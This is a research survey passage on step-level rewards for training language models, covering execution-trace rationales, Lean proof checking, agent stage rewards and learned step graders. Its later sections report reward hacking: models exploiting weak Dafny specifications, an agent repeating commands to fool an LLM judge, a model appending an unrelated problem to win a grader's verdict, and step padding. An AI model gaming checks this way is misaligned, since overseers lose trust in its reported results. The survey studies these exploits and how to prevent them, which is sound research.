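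Training on the raw log did the model great harm, even though the log is the most accurate data in the table. Jung and colleagues attribute this to the log's format, which is so unlike ordinary reasoning that the model stops reasoning in prose on other tasks.

### Checking an explanation against the log

Other researchers have the model write the explanation first, then use the program's run to check it. In *SemCoder*, Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on "monologues", which explain in words what each part of a program does. They ran every program first because they had found that 26.9% of the Python solutions in an earlier dataset didn't run. They kept only the bug explanations that led to a patch matching the correct program's behaviour. This is a form of rejection sampling, so false statements can still get through.

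An explanation that doesn't depend on a log can also cover things no log contains. For example, some of SemCoder's monologues work backwards from a program's output to a possible input. If a function has sorted a list, the list could originally have been in many different orders, so the monologue describes the conditions the input must satisfy. SemCoder scored 63.9% on CRUXEval's output task, compared with 59.0% for GPT-3.5-turbo, a widely used model at the time.

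CodeI/O applied this kind of supervision to large collections of code. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as training a model to predict a function's output, or an input that would produce a given output, by reasoning in ordinary language. Running the function shows whether the prediction is right but doesn't check the reasoning steps that led to it.

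*Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents TracePile, a dataset that extends the check to the steps of each explanation. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct explains a program's run and records the intermediate values, such as the contents of a list after each change, in a fixed format. The researchers compare these values with a log of the real run and discard explanations that disagree with it. They then turn the recorded values back into prose, because models trained on the fixed format produced malformed answers on other tasks.

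TracePile contains 2.6 million explanations, about 19 billion tokens, drawn from programming contests, 30 textbook algorithms and mathematics problems with solver code. The mathematics problems make up 45% of the collection, and for these only the final result is checked, which is no stricter than the test used in rejection sampling.

Chen and colleagues trained several models on TracePile and then on a general set of instructions, and compared them with models that had only the general training. Adding TracePile raised Llama 3 8B's average on eleven mathematics tests from 55.3 to 61.7, and raised the stronger Qwen2.5-7B's from 73.6 to 75.4. When they used TracePile for continued pretraining instead, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 50.9 to 44.8.

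The gains on non-code tasks are largest where the task resembles tracing a program. Accuracy rose from 68.4% to 87.6% on a test of tracking objects as people swap them, from 72% to 82% on multi-step arithmetic, and by about five points on each of two logical deduction tests. The transfer to object tracking is plausible, though not very distant, because following who holds which ball is much like following which variable holds which value.

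TracePile also did better than CodeI/O when each was used for the first stage of training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The scores were 50.8 versus 39.8 on MATH, 35.5 versus 17.6 on predicting program outputs, and 10.8 versus 8.6 on logic-grid puzzles. But the two datasets contain different programs, and their explanations were written by different models. The study did not test a version of TracePile that keeps the explanations its check rejected, so how much the check contributed is unknown. Replacing the traced mathematics with ordinary written solutions gave a slightly higher MATH score, 51.1, but much lower scores on program outputs and logic puzzles.

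### Removing the program from the question

In the methods above, the model usually has the code and only has to follow it. MIMIC, which Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) introduce in *The Imitation Game*, hides the code, so the model also has to find a method. The researchers took 10,008 contest problems with programs that had passed the contest's tests, and had a model rewrite the problems as everyday stories because contest wording seems to trigger memorised code. In a preliminary test, a model tried to write code in 38.7% of its answers to the original problems and got 23.8% right. With the stories, it wrote code in 0.7% of answers and got 42.2% right.

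A model then adds print statements at a few important points in the accepted program, and the researchers run it. If the output matches the known answer, a model uses the printed values to write a solution in the story's terms.

In one example, the task is to join the fragments zb, f, z, qk and q into the alphabetically earliest string. The log lists the fragments in their original order, then in the order f, qk, q, zb, z, and finally the answer, fqkqzbz. The written solution justifies the second order by comparing pairs. For instance, it puts qk before q because qkq comes before qqk alphabetically. This is correct, but none of the comparisons is in the log. The model added them, and no program checked them.

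Zhang and colleagues trained on half MIMIC and half ordinary mathematics solutions, so the fair baseline is a model trained on mathematics solutions alone. Their general reasoning average includes unseen MIMIC questions, which favour their method. On the other five tests, the mixture scored an average of 1.5 points higher than mathematics alone on Qwen3-4B and 0.9 higher on Qwen3-8B, but 0.5 lower on an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

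The study also raises doubts about how robust such gains are. It includes a baseline called ExecGrounded, apparently Jung and colleagues' method, which lowered Qwen3-4B's general average from 58.9 to 47.2. Jung and colleagues had found a small improvement with the same starting model. They let the model think before answering and write up to 16,382 tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues switched thinking off and set a limit of 4,096. The benefit of trace-based rationales may depend heavily on such settings. (The study's figures for TracePile's method are identical to those for training on raw contest problems, so they are probably a copying error.)

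### What true rationales don't correct

Even when every rationale is true, the loss gives all tokens the same weight. In the base-7 example, raising the probability of 14 lowers the probability of wrong values such as 13, but training does this only after a correct beginning. If the trained model later writes 13, it has to continue from a state that its training data never contained. With a step reward, the model writes its own answers during training, so the update acts on the mistakes it makes.

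It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues also trained their models with an outcome reward on about 10,000 MIMIC questions, without any rationales. Qwen3-4B then averaged 69.0 on mathematics, compared with 65.0 after imitation, but both methods averaged about 65 on the five general tests. Pang and colleagues found a much wider gap on their task of matching numbers in company documents. Imitating 10,000 human rationales gave an average F1 of 57.6, outcome reward on 100,000 questions gave 74.3, and the two in sequence gave 78.4. Outcome-reward training used ten times as many questions, though these needed only answers, which are cheaper to collect than rationales.

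The printed values in MIMIC can also serve as a step reward:

$$r = \frac{k}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps in the reference solution and $k$ is the number that the model's answer completes correctly. Compared with an outcome reward, this reward raised Qwen3-8B's mathematics average from 69.4 to 70.5 and its average on the five general tests from 66.2 to 67.4, but lowered its coding average by half a point. Another language model, Qwen3-4B, determines $k$ by reading the answer alongside the true values. The signal therefore comes from a learned grader with an answer key rather than a checker, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as perfectly accurate.

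### Does the truth of the steps matter?

The case for trace-based rationales assumes that models learn more from true steps than from false ones. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics rationales with correct answers, then repeating the training with versions damaged in different ways. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

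| Training rationales | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| 100% of digits random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other rationales | 44.5 |

Wrong answers lowered the score by 3.2 points, and three problems on a 30-question contest account for 2.5 of those points. Shuffling the steps removed the entire gain. The most harmful structural change used steps from other rationales with correct answers. Many of those steps would therefore have passed a check on their own, but they didn't belong together. Li and colleagues conclude that a model learns the structure of long reasoning, such as when to reconsider or try another approach, and that the content of single steps has little effect.

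The digit experiment supports this conclusion less well than it seems to. If a random digit from 0 to 9 replaces a share $c$ of all digits, the right digit still appears with frequency

$$1 - c + \frac{c}{10}.$$

At 50% corruption, the right digit appears 55% of the time and each wrong digit 5%. At 70%, the figures are 37% and 7%. Imitation pushes the model's probabilities towards these frequencies, so the right digit remains the most likely. At 100%, all ten digits are equally common, so nothing true is left to learn and the model collapses. Unlike consistent errors, random errors largely cancel out over thousands of examples. This may be why the invented formulas and lemmas in Chandra and colleagues' experiment did so much more damage. It also suggests that occasional slips in translating a log do little harm, so removing them brings little benefit.

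Pang and colleagues' results also suggest that whether a rationale follows the right procedure matters more than who wrote it. They had a large Qwen3 model write 1,000 rationales for the number-matching task, giving it a description of the reasoning steps and two human examples. After imitation and outcome-reward training on these, the final model scored an F1 of 83.6 on annual reports, compared with 82.3 using 1,000 human rationales and 83.2 using 10,000. A model trained the same way on the large model's unguided reasoning scored only 79.4.

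They limit this claim to tasks where one procedure fits every case, including simulating an algorithm. Tracing a program is such a task, so much of what models gain from trace-based rationales may come from the habit of going through a program line by line and writing down each value, even when some of the values are wrong. Translating the same logs with a consistent error in the values, such as a wrong rule for remainders, would show how much of the gain depends on correct values.

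## Formal proofs: grading each step with the Lean proof checker

In the execution studies, a program could check the values a model reported but not the prose around them. A program can check every line of a formal proof, so Lean, the proof checker in most of the studies below, can grade a model's steps directly. Rewarding a small prover according to those grades has improved its results on one benchmark, but much of the gain may come from where in the text the reward is applied, and less from whether Lean accepts each step.

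### A proof in three lines

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and proving them. A small program called the kernel checks each finished proof. People rarely write proofs in the form the kernel reads. They write tactics, which are short commands that change what remains to be proved, known as the goal. The short proof below, adapted from an example in *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), shows what happens when the line f(t) = 5 − 3t moves down by three units:

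```
theorem shifted_line (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h : f = fun t => 5 - 3 * t) :
    ∀ t, f t - 3 = 2 - 3 * t := by
  intro t
  rw [h]
  ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem and give the name h to the assumption about f. The last three are the proof.

| Tactic | What it does | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | for every t, f(t) − 3 = 2 − 3t |
| `intro t` | takes an arbitrary t | f(t) − 3 = 2 − 3t |
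| `rw [h]` | replaces f with its formula | (5 − 3t) − 3 = 2 − 3t |
| `ring` | does the algebra | none |

Before the kernel checks the proof, Lean elaborates it, turning each tactic into a fully explicit step. It works out the types of all the expressions, matches the tactic to facts in its library and records the goal before and after. If the second tactic were `rw [g]`, elaboration would produce an error, because nothing here is called `g`. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) lists other common errors, such as mismatched types, unsolved goals and timeouts. Lean thus reports whether the whole proof passes and which tactics produced errors.

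### From verdicts to rewards

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use both kinds of verdict. Their seven-billion-parameter models write a whole proof in one go, entirely in Lean, with no reasoning in ordinary language. For each theorem the model writes four proofs. Lean's parser splits each one into tactics, which Kim and Yun put in the order they appear in the text. Each tactic then gets a reward:

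$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the whole proof passes} \\ -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails and the tactic comes before the first error} \\ -0.1 & \text{if the proof fails and the tactic is at or after the first error} \end{cases}$$

First-error propagation treats everything after the first error as failed. The reason is that a language model writes from left to right, so whatever follows a mistake builds on it. This is a simplification, since Lean proofs can branch. A proof of "A if and only if B" has two directions, and a mistake in the first doesn't affect the second, but the rule still marks every tactic in the second as failed.

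Kim and Yun compute a step advantage by subtracting the group's success rate from the tactic's reward. They add it to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only on the tactic's first token, which is usually part of its name, such as `intro` or `rw`.

Suppose one of the four attempts succeeded, and one of the failed proofs has five tactics, with the first error at the third. The success rate is 0.25, so the ordinary GRPO advantages are again −0.58 for each failed proof and +1.73 for the successful one.

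| Tactics | Step reward | Step advantage | Total, first token | Total, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed proof, 1 and 2 | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| Failed proof, 3 to 5 | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| Successful proof, all | 1 | +0.75 | +2.48 | +1.73 |

The two sound tactics get nearly the same penalty as the three failed ones. Whether Lean accepts an individual step accounts for only 0.05 of the difference between any two rows, and the rest depends on whether the whole proof passed. So when some attempts succeed, the method is close to an outcome reward with extra weight on tactic names.

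This doesn't necessarily discourage good openings. If all four attempts begin with the same sound tactic, its step advantages add up to 0.75 − 3 × 0.30 = −0.15, which is close to zero. The penalty mainly affects sound steps that appear only in failed proofs. That is reasonable when the step didn't help, but the penalty also falls on good starts to proofs that the model couldn't finish.

Lean's verdicts have more influence when all four attempts fail. Ordinary GRPO then provides no training signal, whereas the step advantages are −0.05 before the first error and −0.1 from there on. Training therefore discourages every step, but it discourages those from the first error on twice as strongly.

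Oddly, the method can also penalize steps in a slow proof less than sound steps in a proof that fails quickly. If Lean can't finish checking a proof within 15 seconds, the proof and all its tactics get a reward of zero. In the example above, this would give a step advantage of −0.25, compared with −0.30 for sound steps in a proof that fails quickly.

### Results on two benchmarks

Kim and Yun trained two models on 10,000 random examples from STP, a collection of 3.26 million Lean proofs. One was STP-Lean, an existing prover. The other was a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that they had first trained to imitate 500,000 proofs from the same collection. They tested both on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of problems from undergraduate textbooks. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 64 attempts passes. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with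 standard deviations.

| Further training | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, MiniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 19.1 ± 0.4 | 57.2 ± 0.2 | 17.7 ± 0.0 |
| Outcome reward | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 17.6 ± 0.8 |
| Step reward | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 0.8 | 57.8 ± 1.0 | 17.6 ± 0.3 |
| Both | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 57.8 ± 0.4 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

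The largest gain is STP-Lean's 2.5 points on MiniF2F, about twice the gain from outcome reward alone. MiniF2F's test set has 244 problems, so the gain is about six problems, and the lead over outcome reward is about three. On ProofNet, STP-Lean doesn't improve with 64 attempts. With 32 attempts it rises from 17.2% to 18.6%, which suggests that training helped it find some proofs in fewer attempts without widening the range of problems it could solve. The DeepSeek model gains less than a point on each benchmark.

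The standard deviations seem to come from sampling repeatedly from one trained model. If so, they leave out the variation between training runs, which could easily be as large as the three-problem lead.

Without the outcome reward, the step reward did little, and it lowered STP-Lean's ProofNet score. Kim and Yun suggest this is because local feedback gives the model no overall objective. That explanation is incomplete, since every tactic in a successful proof gets a step reward of 1, so even the step-only run rewarded finished proofs.

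In these runs, Kim and Yun didn't test imitation on the same 10,000 examples, although the collection contains proofs to imitate. Both models had already learned from imitation, so the results show that rewards can improve such models further, but not whether the same effort spent on more imitation would have done as well. Kim and Yun also didn't compare Lean with a learned step grader, because they knew of no suitable set of labelled steps for formal proofs.

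It is also unclear whether a stronger prover would benefit. According to *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solves 75.6% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts. Ordinary outcome-reward training left that score unchanged, although it raised a weaker model from 63.1% to 65.5%. Larger systems are stronger still. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solves nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a set of competition and graduate-level problems.

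The method at least needs little compute. Training took less than a day on four A6000 GPUs. Outcome reward already requires running Lean on every proof, so sorting and scoring the tactics adds almost no computation.

### How much do Lean's step verdicts matter?

Kim and Yun retrained STP-Lean with parts of the method changed. These are the scores with 64 attempts.

| Version | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
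|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Same penalty (−0.1) for all tactics in failed proofs | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
| Larger penalty (−0.5) from the first error on | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.8 |
| No first-error propagation | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |
| Success rate not subtracted | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 18.3 ± 0.5 |
| Step advantage on all tokens of the tactic | 57.8 ± 0.7 | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
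| Step advantage on the last token | 57.5 ± 0.6 | 17.7 ± 0.5 |

The most informative variant gives every tactic the same penalty. It ignores which tactics Lean accepted, so it differs from an ordinary outcome reward only by putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic. It scores 58.7% on MiniF2F, half a point below the full method, and with 32 attempts it scores slightly above the full method (57.7% against 57.1%). On ProofNet it scores about a point lower with either number of attempts, a difference of roughly two problems out of 186. Raising the larger penalty to 0.5, which makes the difference between sound and failed steps roughly ten times as large, does not improve results on either benchmark.

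Moving the step advantage away from the first token lowers the MiniF2F score more, by 1.4 to 1.7 points. Kim and Yun attribute this to the first token's role in selecting the tactic, which determines the strategy and shapes the goals that follow. The ablations fit this explanation better than they fit the claim that the model learns from Lean's verdicts on single steps.

Removing first-error propagation lowers both scores by about a point, which Kim and Yun treat as a significant loss. But the loss may be noise, because the change only moves some rewards from −0.1 to −0.05, and the version with no distinction between steps scores about as well.

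Kim and Yun also varied the time Lean had to check each proof. A limit of five seconds gave the worst results because it cut off even fairly simple proofs, leaving few successes to learn from. Fifteen seconds gave the best balance, and limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes beat 30. They suspect that a tighter limit favours short, standard proofs, which are also less likely to contain errors.

### Sound steps and useful steps

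A tactic that Lean certifies as valid may still not help the proof. If we added `have k : 1 = 1 := rfl` to the three-line proof above, Lean would accept this true but useless fact. Because the proof would still pass, the added line would earn the same reward of 1 as the necessary ones.

Kim and Yun give an example from one of their model's failed proofs. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns functions on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The model substitutes nine pairs of small numbers, simplifies the results and calls `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers. Every substitution is valid, but nine special cases don't determine f for all integers, and `omega` fails. Kim and Yun's formula penalises the earlier steps slightly less than it penalises `omega`, although they express regret that their method doesn't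 penalise those steps at all.

Measuring progress is harder than measuring validity. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* tried a bonus for tactics that reduce the number of open goals, but this lowered the MiniF2F score from 68.4% to 67.2%. A likely reason is that the bonus overlooks necessary steps that don't reduce the number of goals. In the three-line proof, `intro t` and `rw [h]` both leave one goal open and would get no bonus, yet `ring` can't finish the proof without them.

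Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, judge usefulness by what happens next. Their prover works one tactic at a time, trying several at each goal and searching through the results. They grade a tactic 2 if it lies on a completed proof, 0 if Lean rejects it, and 1 if Lean accepts it but the search runs out of time without finding a proof. One of their examples of the middle grade comes from trying to prove, for positive u and v, that

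$$\sum_i \left(u_i \log\frac{u_i}{v_i} - u_i + v_i\right) \ge 0.$$

Moving the terms $v_i$ into a separate sum is correct algebra, but a prover can't then finish by showing that each sum is at least zero. The new sum is clearly positive, while the remaining terms can be negative. For example, they come to −1 when there is a single term and u = v = 1.

Li and colleagues then trained the prover on pairs of tactics tried at the same goal, raising the probability of the one that led to a proof relative to the other. On 400 optimisation problems, ordinary training of this kind raised success in a single search from 28.75% to 31.0%. Also training the prover to avoid valid but unproductive tactics raised it to 36.25%. With 32 searches per problem, the advantage shrank to 1.5 percentage points (53.5% against 52.0%), since more searching makes up for some wasted steps. The middle grade, for valid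 but unproductive tactics, is only an estimate, like the labels used to train learned step graders, because a longer search might have found a proof.

The same study contains strong evidence for imitation. The starting model solved 13.25% of the problems in a single search. Most of the rise to 28.75% came from a loop in which the model searches for proofs, keeps those that Lean accepts and learns to imitate them. But imitating Lean proofs translated from textbooks made the model worse, even though Lean had accepted those steps too. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model learning tactics that were typical of the textbooks but didn't suit its own way of searching. Correctness wasn't enough to make good training data, as was also the case with the raw execution logs that harmed Jung and colleagues' model.

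Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, come closest to directly testing what Lean's rejections add to imitation. They trained a model to imitate proofs found by search, then trained it further to avoid tactics that had caused errors. The extra stage raised its MiniF2F score from 64.58% to 64.98% with 64 searches and from 70.38% to 70.83% with 2,048. Each gain is about one problem, well within the three- or four-point range between repeated runs. One likely reason for the small gains is that Lean already discards invalid tactics during the search, so proposing fewer of them mostly saves time.

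### Checking an agent's actions

Outside mathematics, someone first has to state formally what counts as success. Translating ordinary language into formal statements is difficult, and models can exploit a weak statement. Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some models were exploiting gaps in the specifications. For instance, a specification that asks only for a sorted list would accept an empty one. After Tan removed the flawed tasks and let models revise their work using the verifier's feedback, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

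*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) applies Lean to agents that repair software and carry out command-line tasks. The agent explores the task and writes a plan in stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and testing the fix. A language model translates the plan into Lean, with conditions that must hold before and after each stage. As the agent works, another model call assigns each of its actions to a stage.

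The reward combines three checks. The task's own tests give an outcome reward α of 1 or −1. Each stage gets a reward β of 1 if its final conditions hold and −1 if they don't. Together they give

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,\beta & \text{if the task succeeds} \\ -1 + 0.2\,\beta & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

An action gets a reward of at most −1 if it breaks one of six fixed rules against padding, such as running the same command three times in a row, waiting for no reason or printing constant text. To limit reward hacking, Wang and colleagues use the stage and rule rewards only when none of the agent's 32 attempts at a task succeeds or at least 75% do. Otherwise, they reward only the outcome.

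Advantages are calculated separately for each type of stage. If every attempt fails but half the actions in the testing stage belong to attempts that completed it, those actions get −0.8 and the others −1.2. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A failed attempt can therefore get a positive update for a stage it completed, which cannot happen under Kim and Yun's formula.

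The trained agents improved on their starting models on all three benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of 89 command-line tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | TerminalBench 2.0 | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, before | 44.0 | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| 9B, after | 64.2 | 32.8 | 29.5 |
| 27B, before | 83.0 | 64.7 | 69.6 |
| 27B, after | 84.2 | 68.2 | 77.3 |

These figures show the effect of the whole training process, including the outcome reward. In a shorter comparison on software repair, the smaller model reached 56.0% after 30 training steps with all three rewards. With outcome reward alone, it improved for about 15 steps, but by step 20 it had fallen back roughly to its starting score. The full method clearly did better, but because the outcome-only run collapsed, it is hard to judge how much the stage rewards would add to a stable one.

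Removing the rules against padding lowered the result from 56.0% to 49.4%. Without those rules, the agent also repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model, because a show of activity could mislead the language model that judged some of the stage conditions. This is good evidence that simple checks a program can run without judgment are useful, even when they cover only a small part of the agent's behaviour.

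The stage reward is only partly a checked reward. Lean or Python tests the conditions that a program can decide, and a language model judges the rest. Language models also translate the plan and divide the actions into stages. Lean guarantees that the verdict follows from these inputs, but the inputs can be wrong. Wang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 review 1,200 attempts, and it found errors in 8.0% of the translated conditions, 6.2% of the stage assignments and 4.8% of the stage rewards.

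One of their case studies shows the value and limits of stage rewards. The task is to write a list of text-replacement rules that generates every legal move in a chess position. Successive versions of the larger model completed two of eight stages, then four of seven, five of six and finally all five. The outcome reward was −1 for the first three versions, so only the stage reward reflected their improvement. But the second version received full credit for a stage that was supposed to remove moves leaving the king in check. Its rules for knights and pawns were off by one square, so it missed checks from those pieces and produced illegal moves.

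## Mathematics and logic in ordinary language

Lean can check a proof line by line because every line has one exact meaning. Most of the mathematics and logic that language models write is prose, and no program can reliably determine what a sentence of prose means. Researchers have tried paying people to grade the steps, training models to grade them, comparing the numbers in them with a reference solution, and having the model restate each step in a form a prover can check. Restating has produced the largest gains in sound reasoning, though only on logic puzzles whose premises came with formal translations.

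### How step feedback began

A model's final-answer error and reasoning error can change independently. The first is the share of problems it gets wrong, and the second is the share of its right answers that rest on flawed steps. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers for school word problems and found similar final-answer error. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* recounts that answer feedback needed fewer labels but often left the reasoning "flaky", while step feedback greatly reduced errors in the reasoning.

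A year later, Lightman and colleagues had people judge about 800,000 steps in solutions to some 12,000 problems, and trained a grader to predict the judgments. They used the grader to pick the best of many finished solutions, without training the model that wrote them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an improvement of about 8% over a grader trained on final answers.

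Human labels on that scale are expensive. Math-Shepherd, released at the end of 2023, replaced them with labels computed from repeated completions, the same method that gave a false step a label of 0.6 in the toy program.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that the labels can also mislead a model about which method to use. Suppose a model can use two methods for a problem. The routine one reaches the answer nine times in ten, whatever the model does next. The clever one always works if the model takes the right second step, which it does half the time. Labels based on completions are 0.9 and 0.9 for the two routine steps, a total of 1.8, and 0.5 and 1 for the two clever steps, a total of 1.5. A model that maximises the total will choose the routine method, even though it could succeed every time with the clever one.

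Scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of success solves this problem. If the model initially uses both methods equally often, its chance of success starts at 0.7. The clever steps then score −0.2 and +0.5, and the routine ones +0.2 and 0, so the clever method has the higher total, 0.3 compared with 0.2. Jia and his co-authors proved that this kind of score always preserves the best strategy, though it still doesn't measure truth.

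Graders trained on completions also seem worse at finding errors. ProcessBench tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions, or recognise that there is none. *SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 31.5 for Math-Shepherd's grader and 56.5 for one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. The two graders started from different models, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

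DeepSeek's researchers tried learned step graders while developing R1 and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to decide whether it is correct, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human ones don't scale. A learned grader was also vulnerable to reward hacking, and retraining it complicated the process. R1-Zero's success with outcome rewards alone weakened the case for step feedback.

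### Matching steps to a reference solution

For arithmetic, a simple program can replace the learned grader. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* uses GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose reference solutions spell out each calculation. A program extracts the calculations from the model's text and compares them with the reference. The step reward is the share of calculations that match, with a penalty if the model writes more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

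This check tests only whether a model's steps agree with one particular solution. One of the study's problems asks for the perimeter of a rectangle measuring 20 by 15 feet. If the reference solution doubles each side and then adds the results (40, 30, 70), a model that adds the sides and then doubles the sum (35, 70) makes no mistake but matches on only one of its two steps.

The study trained the same half-billion-parameter model with five different rewards. The last two columns come from a smaller sample of 45 questions, which omits two of the mixtures.

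| Reward | Right answers, 1,319 questions | Valid reasoning, 45 questions | Steps matching the reference, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% | | |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4% | | |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |

Rewarding only the steps produced the most correct answers, ten points more than rewarding only the outcome. The last calculation in a reference solution is usually the answer, so the step reward also includes an answer check, which helps explain this result. The untrained model scored 33.1% when answering directly, without writing out steps, so some of every gain over it may come simply from writing out steps.

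The same model had the least valid reasoning. According to the study's abstract, it produced more valid steps, but only ten of its 45 sampled solutions had valid reasoning throughout, compared with 18 for the outcome-only model. It also matched the reference less often than the untrained model did, although its training rewarded only matching. Its solutions were the longest, differing from the reference length by about six and a half steps on average. It may have added unnecessary calculations to the right ones.

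These results all come from single training runs, and the dip at 10% steps suggests how uneven such runs can be. The authors attribute the dip to conflicting signals, but chance would explain it equally well. The more cautious conclusion is that rewarding matching numbers can improve answers without improving the argument around the numbers.

### Learned graders under supervision

A learned grader can score steps that have no reference solution, but a model in training can learn to write steps that score well without being correct. *VeriGate* limits the grader's influence by using it only when an answer check gives GRPO no training signal. The model writes eight answers to a problem. If some are right and some wrong, training uses the ordinary outcome reward and ignores the grader. If all are right, the problem needs no further work. The grader scores the steps only if all eight are wrong.

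That last case is common. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH training set, and on 39.9% after a full pass through the data.

When the grader does run, each step receives its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Suppose a group has two wrong answers, the first with step scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and the second with 0.4 and 0.2. The sums are 1.2 and 0.3 for the first answer and 0.6 and 0.2 for the second. Subtracting their mean (0.575) and dividing by their standard deviation (about 0.39) gives advantages of +1.60 and −0.71 for the first answer and +0.06 and −0.96 for the second. Training therefore makes the first answer's promising opening step more likely, even though the answer was wrong.

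The study compares several versions of the method on the smaller model. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training signal | Average |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 24.8 |
| Grader only, one score per answer | 10.0 |
| Grader only, scores kept on steps | 21.7 |
| One score per answer, under the answer check | 26.7 |
| Scores kept on steps, under the answer check (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

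Both uses of the grader did better than an ordinary outcome reward with the answer check, and worse without it. With the check in place, keeping the step scores added only 1.1 points, so most of the benefit comes from restricting the grader. VeriGate's abstract reports an improvement of about 20%, which is an average of relative gains. The gain in percentage points is 3.0, and about two thirds of that comes from a single set of school competition problems. Another variant of GRPO that uses only outcome rewards averaged 26.6. For a seven-billion-parameter model, VeriGate's gain over ordinary GRPO was 1.6 points.

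The study also shows that a model can score well with its grader while getting almost every answer wrong. On a set of especially hard problems, a model trained on the grader's combined score averaged 0.51 from that grader but only 0.03 from a second, independent one, and 1.7% of its answers were right. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two graders, with 1.6% right. Wrong answers with high scores tended to be longer and to have more steps, and they overused certain structural phrases.

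*VeriGate* includes a proof that one kind of inflation can't help the model. If all the summed scores for a problem rise by the same amount, the advantages don't change. But the sums don't rise equally when the grader adds the same bonus to every step, because an early step's sum also includes the bonuses for the steps that follow it. Such a grader would therefore still favour long answers, and the study found that the inflated answers tended to be long.

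### Three ways to fool a grader

Rahman and colleagues give the most detailed account of such exploits. They trained their grader without reference answers. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each training solution 16 times, and the majority vote on each step became its label. The trained grader outputs a judgment and explanation for each step, followed by a verdict on the whole solution.

When the reward was that verdict alone, the model in training learned to append a different problem that it could solve after failing the one it was given. In one case the question was how long a walk would take, including a stop at a coffee shop. The model got it wrong, added an unrelated matrix multiplication, and received the full reward. Rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, but accuracy on competition problems fell almost to zero. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing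 after it, prevented this.

A reward that included the share of correct steps led to padding instead. The formula was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is 1 if the verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise. One solution had 19 steps early in training and 39 later on, with simple additions spread over several lines. If two steps are wrong in both versions, the longer one earns only 0.02 more. GRPO can make that matter a great deal, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. When all the answers in a group receive the same verdict, tiny differences in $k/n$ determine the whole update.

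The same trick would work on a perfect checker, since splitting one true step into two also raises the share of true steps. ExecVerify avoids this because the program's run determines the number of questions, whereas in prose the model's own writing determines what counts as a step.

Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. A correct solution in ten steps then earned 0.1 per step, while the same solution written as one step earned 1. The model learned to put its whole solution into a single step, which left the grader with no intermediate steps to judge.

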